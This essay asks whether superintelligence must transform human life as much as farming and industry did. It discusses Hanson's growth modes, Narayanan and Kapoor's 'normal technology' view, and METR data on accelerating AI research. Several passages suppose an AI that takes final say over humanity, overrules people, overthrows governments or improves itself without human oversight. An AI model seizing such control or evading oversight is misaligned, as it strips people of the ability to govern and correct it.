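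Two revolutions are a small sample, and they aren't independent, since industry could arise only in societies that already farmed. The sample is also biased, because historians call these changes revolutions for having spread and lasted, which leaves out any change that people tried, disliked and gave up. The two cases show that a change can spread widely and eventually benefit people enormously while making life worse for many who live through it. They can't show that the next great change will begin painfully, or that the descendants of those who endure it will benefit. Some improvements, such as smallpox vaccination and antibiotics, have helped almost at once.

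British workers eventually gained because employers still needed them, which strengthened their demands for higher pay and the vote. Crafts writes that economists looking for a historical example of rapid labour-saving technology badly hurting labour's share of income "must look elsewhere". If he is right, the Industrial Revolution is weak evidence that people whose labour nobody needs would eventually gain too, or that they would have to wait as long.

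## Must any of these futures change human life as much?

People who think that any future beside a superintelligence would change human life as much as farming or industry did can argue for it like this:

1. A superintelligence can do most work, research and governing.
2. In any future where humans survive beside one, either somebody uses those abilities (perhaps the AI itself) or something equally powerful holds them back.
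3. If somebody uses them, then who works, who decides or how long people live changes at least as much as it did with farming or industry.
4. If something holds them back, that thing decides what humanity may do, which is just as large a change.

The first premise follows almost directly from what "superintelligence" means, though a government also needs people who obey it, or robots that force them to. The second has a small gap, because a company could build a superintelligence, get scared and leave it switched off, and then a locked door would be enough to hold it back. After spending billions of dollars on it, the company probably wouldn't leave it off for long. The last two premises are more doubtful. The third is satisfied if any one of three things changes, and under the fourth, even a future in which nothing seems to happen counts as a revolution.

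### Four hard cases

If Tegmark's protector god took over today, people would still go to work, vote, and die at roughly the ages they do now, with slightly better luck. A historian in 2200 who drew Muehlhauser's six curves would see no jump when the AI took charge, although she might wonder why there had been so few wars. The AI would have the final say on everything, so in that sense who decides would have changed completely. But many people in the past have believed that a hidden protector watched over them, and their daily lives were much the same whether or not they were right.

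Musk's reserve is an even harder case for the argument if it covers the whole Earth and the AI operates elsewhere. The people inside keep their jobs, elections and hospitals. Historians measure the effects of farming and industry by comparing life before and after, and by that measure the reserve changes nothing. A defender of the argument can reply that the people inside have lost the rest of the universe and the chance to build advanced AI of their own, but that compares their lives with what might have been. The size of that loss depends on how much growth was possible. An economy that grows by 3% a year is about 2.6 million times as large after 500 years. A reserve that kept everything as it is today would be an enormous loss if such growth were possible and hardly any loss if it weren't, though life inside would be the same in both cases.

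A world that bans the technology has no superintelligence, so strictly it falls outside the claim. Some people might still count it as support, because they think only a frighteningly powerful government could enforce the ban. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson argues that laws against cheap robots would create a black market unless governments enforced them harshly and everywhere. He was thinking of machines that anyone can copy once they exist, but stopping the first superintelligence might only require inspecting the largest data centres, at least for a while. Inspectors already check nuclear plants in most countries, and few people think about it. Inspections like these would change life only modestly, while the worldwide surveillance in Tegmark's *1984* would change it enormously, so the fourth premise holds for some bans and fails for others.

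Some communities might opt out. About 400,000 Amish live in North America, and most still travel by horse and buggy, but the economy around them has changed their lives anyway. In northern Indiana, many Amish men work in factories that build motorhomes, partly because young families can't afford farmland. A community that refused superintelligence would face the same pressure if AIs competed for its land. If most of humanity opted out, that would refute the claim that superintelligence must change human life as much as the earlier revolutions did. A few million people opting out would not, just as the Sentinelese don't refute the claim that industry changed human life.

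### A changed world and an unchanged day

In 1850 a rice farmer in inland China probably ploughed much as his great-grandfather had, but industry had already changed the world he lived in. Eight years earlier, British steamships had helped defeat his country in the First Opium War. Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) makes a similar point about everyone outside Europe, who discovered in the 19th century what it was like to have no industry when their opponents did.

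Nuclear weapons changed relations between great powers but not most people's daily routines. Washing machines saved hundreds of millions of people hours of work each week without shifting power between countries. So far, AI seems more like nuclear weapons. In November 2026, the month AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a historian of technology told a conference that people were adopting generative AI in an entirely ordinary and even boring way, according to *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026).

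The argument supports the claim that the world would change much more strongly than the claim that everyone's daily life would. Anything that could overrule all of humanity would change who makes decisions more than any king or parliament has. If a few people kept a superintelligence under their control, they would have that power instead. But the protector god and reserve futures are both possible, and in either one daily life could go on almost as before.

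Futures in which human life changes less are also rather specific. The AI would have to care enough about people to leave them alone, yet withhold cures for cancer and machines that could do their work, or else people would have to turn these down. Most other ways the AI might keep people alive would change their daily lives a great deal. It is therefore much easier to defend the claim that superintelligence would probably change human life as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did than the claim that it must.

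### What counts as transformative AI?

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy introduced the idea of transformative AI, which he defined as AI that brings on a transition "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy later found that most people took this to mean something much smaller, like the "fourth industrial revolution" that business leaders talk about. On Muehlhauser's curves, the so-called second and third industrial revolutions are far smaller than the first, so a fourth of similar size wouldn't count as transformative.

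Under this definition, AI can be transformative before people feel the change. Open Philanthropy gave at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, by which it meant that events by then might more or less guarantee the effects. It suggested that the effects of the Industrial Revolution may have been almost inevitable by 1810, though most had not yet happened. That may be right, but nobody could have checked it in 1810, and a forecast of this kind for 2036 will be just as hard to judge in 2036.

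Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) proposed three levels in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* to make the term more precise. Each involves a practically irreversible change, meaning that no motivated group could undo it, whatever its knowledge and resources. The levels differ in how much of life the change affects and how extreme it is.

| Level | What the AI could change for good | Past example |
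|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Mainly one area, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Most important parts of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | Most of life, so drastically that measures of human wellbeing change course | Farming, industry |

Confusingly, Karnofsky's transformative AI belongs on the top level, not the one called "transformative". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also point out that no technology seems to have reached the top level alone. The steam engine needed factories, railways and much else. This counts less against a superintelligence than against other inventions, because a superintelligence could do research and invent the other technologies needed.

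The hard cases don't fit the levels well. The protector god's rule is nearly impossible to reverse, but it hardly affects work, health or income, so it seems to belong on the lowest level with nuclear weapons. The reserve might reach the top level because a further clause covers AI that reverses a trend people thought was permanent, and two centuries of economic growth could be such a trend.

Because these definitions describe effects, "Transformative AI would change human life as much as farming did" is true by definition, just as "a fatal illness kills people" is, and we learn nothing about the future from it. The definition of superintelligence mentions only abilities, so whether a superintelligence would be transformative is a real question. Refusing to call any AI superintelligent until it had transformed society would not answer that question, because it would make this claim true by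 definition too.

The debate about jobs has the same problem. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) thinks the dispute comes down to whether AI can do everything a human can, only better. On this view, whether any jobs will be left follows almost tautologically from the answer. That goes slightly too far, because a machine that could do every job might still not get every job. People pay to watch human sprinters, and a government can forbid robot judges.

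### Will the economy speed up again?

Another argument for expecting a huge change comes from economic history and doesn't depend on what anyone means by intelligence. A growth mode is a long period in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady pace. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted such modes to estimates of world output over two million years. His later article for IEEE Spectrum gives these rounded figures:

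| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed compared with the mode before | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | – | 9 |
| Farming | 900 years | About 250 times as fast | 7 |
| Industry | 15 years | 60 times as fast | 10 by 2008 |

Suppose the next mode is also between 60 and 250 times as fast as the last. The economy would then double every

15 years / 60 = 3 months, or 15 years / 250 = 3 weeks

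Hanson's article gives an even shorter range, from a week to a month. That range fits better with his 1998 model, in which industrial growth is still speeding up toward a doubling time of 6.3 years. But world output has since grown by around 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years, so there is no sign of that speedup.

If each growth mode lasts for about the same number of doublings, the next one is already overdue. Hanson also considers the growth of animal brains, which doubled 16 times before humans appeared. If industry lasts for as many doublings, the next mode will arrive by about 2075. Once the change became noticeable, the economy might take three years to reach yearly doubling and could grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

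Hanson thinks machines with human abilities are the most likely cause, because improving one part of an economy does little for the whole. Even a perfect way of making goods would mainly cut the cost of manufacturing equipment, which he put at less than a tenth of American output. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so cheap artificial workers would affect nearly everything.

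Two past transitions can't support much of this. If the next speed-up is a random draw from the same distribution as the first two, each of the three is equally likely to be the middle one. The next speed-up therefore has only a one in three chance of falling between 60 and 250, and the same chance of falling below 60. Even this is generous, because it assumes that a third transition is coming and will resemble the others.

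One of the two speeds is poorly measured because it is an average based on only two population figures. Hanson starts with about 10,000 early humans two million years ago and ends with about 4 million people just before farming. That 400-fold increase is 8.6 doublings, or one about every 230,000 years. The average would be the same if the population had stayed level for most of that time and then grown rapidly. The summary of Hanson's later version says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new growth mode within a century.

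History may not have had separate modes at all. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a commenter who has modelled the same history describes a single accelerating process in which the growth rate g depends on the size of the economy, y:

g = s × y^B

Growth is steady if B is 0, but if B is above 0, a bigger economy grows faster, perhaps because more people have more ideas. The commenter estimates that B has been about 0.55 over the past 12,000 years, so each doubling of the economy would raise its growth rate by almost half. Under his model, world output had only about a one-in-ten chance of being as high as it was in 1820, which is a mild sign that industry was a sudden jump. He also admits the data may be too poor for elaborate mathematics to help.

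Curves like this reach infinity on a definite date. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade of their paper. Hanson calls such forecasts infamous warnings against taking a model too literally, and that warning applies to his own forecasts too.

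Growth modes also describe the world economy more than anyone's daily life. Farming made the economy grow 250 times as fast, but the average farmer ate no better as a result. A machine economy could double every three weeks while people living on a reserve inside it noticed no change.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

The best-known case for a slower change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that people can keep control of AI as a tool, and that its effects will take decades to arrive. "Normal" doesn't mean trivial here, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. They expect slow change because it happens in stages, each with its own limit on speed. Researchers first have to invent a method, then companies have to build products with it, and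 then people and organizations have to change how they work.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that AI can't remove many of these limits by redesigning itself, because the limits lie outside it. For example, air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although everyone can see the harm caused by the delay in replacing it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if the technology improves quickly, so they don't think a breakthrough should count as evidence against their view, or a disappointing model as evidence for it.

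A simple formula shows how much a bottleneck can matter. If AI does a share s of a job k times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, four to find it and six to test it on patients. Even if AI found drugs instantly, development would be only 1.7 times as fast. If AI did 90% of the work a thousand times as fast, development would still be just under ten times as fast. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also use clinical trials as an example, but they treat the testing bottleneck as a problem to work on, asking whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and how regulators would have to change.

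Some bottlenecks look much firmer than others. Finding out whether a drug is safe for ten years takes ten years, unless somebody can predict the answer. A permit takes ten years only because officials take that long. *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* accepts that such obstacles will hold AI back "for a while" and then imagines a way around them. Ten thousand robots land on the asteroid Ceres, where nobody issues permits, and build copies of themselves. They double every year for ten years and then every six months for another ten, which makes

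10,000 × 2^10 × 2^20 ≈ 10 trillion robots

This is only a story, and it assumes robots can make everything they need, including computer chips, from materials on an asteroid. But it is a fair reply to anyone who thinks human institutions would slow AI down everywhere.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case is mostly about a world without a superintelligence. They consider the idea incoherent as people usually describe it, partly because human ability includes what people can do with tools, including AI. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, AI might be superhuman at mathematics without being especially good at politics, and the first premise would fail for governing. Their argument applies much less if a superintelligence does arrive, because it assumes that people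 stay in charge of how AI spreads.

They may also disagree less about the size of the change than about its speed. Their essay compares AI to electricity, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone put on the middle level. But in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) called AI transformative "on the scale of the industrial revolution", which belongs on the top level. He defended the original framework unless some break occurs, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. Even then, he argued, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He made the same case in October on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

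*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI with three earlier technologies. AI's risks are global and permanent, like those of nuclear technology, and it reorganizes work as the machines of the Industrial Revolution did. Its spread continues a fifty-year pattern in computing of falling costs and a few dominant producers. Makrehchi argues that new institutions eventually absorbed every past upheaval, and so expects institutions to cope with AI's usual effects, though perhaps not with its rarest and worst ones.

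Makrehchi's list of upheavals leaves out farming but includes the Columbian Exchange, the mixing of peoples, crops and diseases that began in 1492. European states did absorb it, but the Aztec and Inca empires were destroyed within about fifty years. Some societies' institutions can survive an upheaval that destroys those of others, and humans living alongside a superintelligence might be in the position of the Incas.

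Makrehchi also proposes five tests for telling a sharp break from a continuing trend:

- whether simple trends still predict what AI can do
- whether AI improves itself without human oversight
- whether harm grows faster than people's ability to control it
- whether computing power, energy and data still limit AI
- whether jobs, schools and laws adapt within years or fail within months

### How fast is AI moving?

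The evidence from 2026 bears mostly on the second and fourth of these tests. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, rates tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, and looks for the length at which an AI succeeds half the time. That was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the best public models now manage up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, mostly in software. The length doubles about every 3.6 months, so in a year it grows by a factor of

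2^(12 / 3.6) ≈ 10

Forecasters have had trouble keeping up. In January 2026, when the best model stood at about five hours, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the figure would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative because a new model had already reached about 12 hours, although that estimate was very rough, with a range from 5 to 66 hours.

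METR also spent three months inside Anthropic measuring how much AI speeds up the company's own research. Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes METR's findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. AI capabilities there are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own work probably explains most of the gain. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. But METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the reasoning.

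A twofold speed-up doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he did before, but he is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. He thinks the result rules out the strictest views, under which a shortage of computing power for experiments would already have cancelled the gain from extra researchers, though the shortage could still come later.

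Progress also appears uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can train AI by trial and error. When Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects AI to become superhuman at the engineering behind AI within a few years without becoming dramatically different in nature. Running a country is more like open-ended research than like solving a mathematics problem, so this evidence supports the first premise less well for governing than for programming or mathematics.

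Forecasts still differ widely, but few of them are distant any more:

- The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said early in 2026 that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.
- Ege Erdil, one of the more cautious researchers, gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives more than 50%. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, also reports Erdil's median date for full automation, which is 2040.
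- Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence strong enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept any of the milder ones and still expect AI's effects to take decades. Even that would be fast compared with either earlier revolution, and somebody born today could live through the whole change.

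### Measure by measure

The table compares the two revolutions with the smallest and largest changes that a superintelligence might bring if humans survive. The smallest come from the reserve and the protector god. The largest come from several different futures and couldn't all happen to the same people.

| Measure | Farming | Industry, by 2000 | Superintelligence, smallest change | Superintelligence, largest change |
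|---|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 200-fold | 6-fold | None | Trillions of digital people |
| Energy per person | 7.6-fold | 6-fold | None | 4 trillion-fold, if eight billion people shared all the Sun's output |
| Income per person | Little lasting change | More than 30-fold | None | Depends on the share people keep |
| Life expectancy | Little change | About 36 more years | None | 1,000 years or more, without ageing |
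| Who works | Most people became farmers | In rich countries, most people left farming | People keep their jobs | Nobody needs a job |
| Who decides | Kings and states, after thousands of years | About half the world's people gained democracy | People, until an AI overrules them | An AI, openly and for good |

The largest changes would exceed both revolutions on most measures, though this is less certain for income. People who kept 1% of an economy that had grown 1,000-fold would gain less than the industrial revolution brought, and matching it would take about 3%. In the column of smallest changes, only who makes the decisions differs from today, so the claim that life must change as much as it did in those revolutions depends entirely on that row.

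Two other changes have no precedent. First, humans would no longer be the most capable agents on Earth. *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* therefore ranks advanced AI above farming and industry, beside the rise of *Homo sapiens*. Second, nobody could catch up with a superintelligence by studying, and catching up at all might require becoming something other than a biological human. In the earlier revolutions, people who fell behind could sometimes catch up by learning the new way of life. Foragers' children could become farmers, and Japan went from having almost no modern industry in 1868 to defeating Russia in 1905.

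The other new thing is minds that anyone can copy. Until now, each new worker has needed about two decades of care and teaching, which has limited how fast any society could grow. Copying would also make some of the measures themselves hard to interpret. Suppose that eight billion humans earn $13,000 a year on average, and that their income then rises tenfold while 800 billion digital people join them, each living on $876 a year. Average income becomes

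(8 × 130,000 + 800 × 876) / 808 ≈ $2,150

Every human is ten times as rich, yet average income, counting the digital people, has fallen by more than 80%. A graph of income can't show whether that is progress, because the answer depends on whether the digital people are conscious and glad to be alive.
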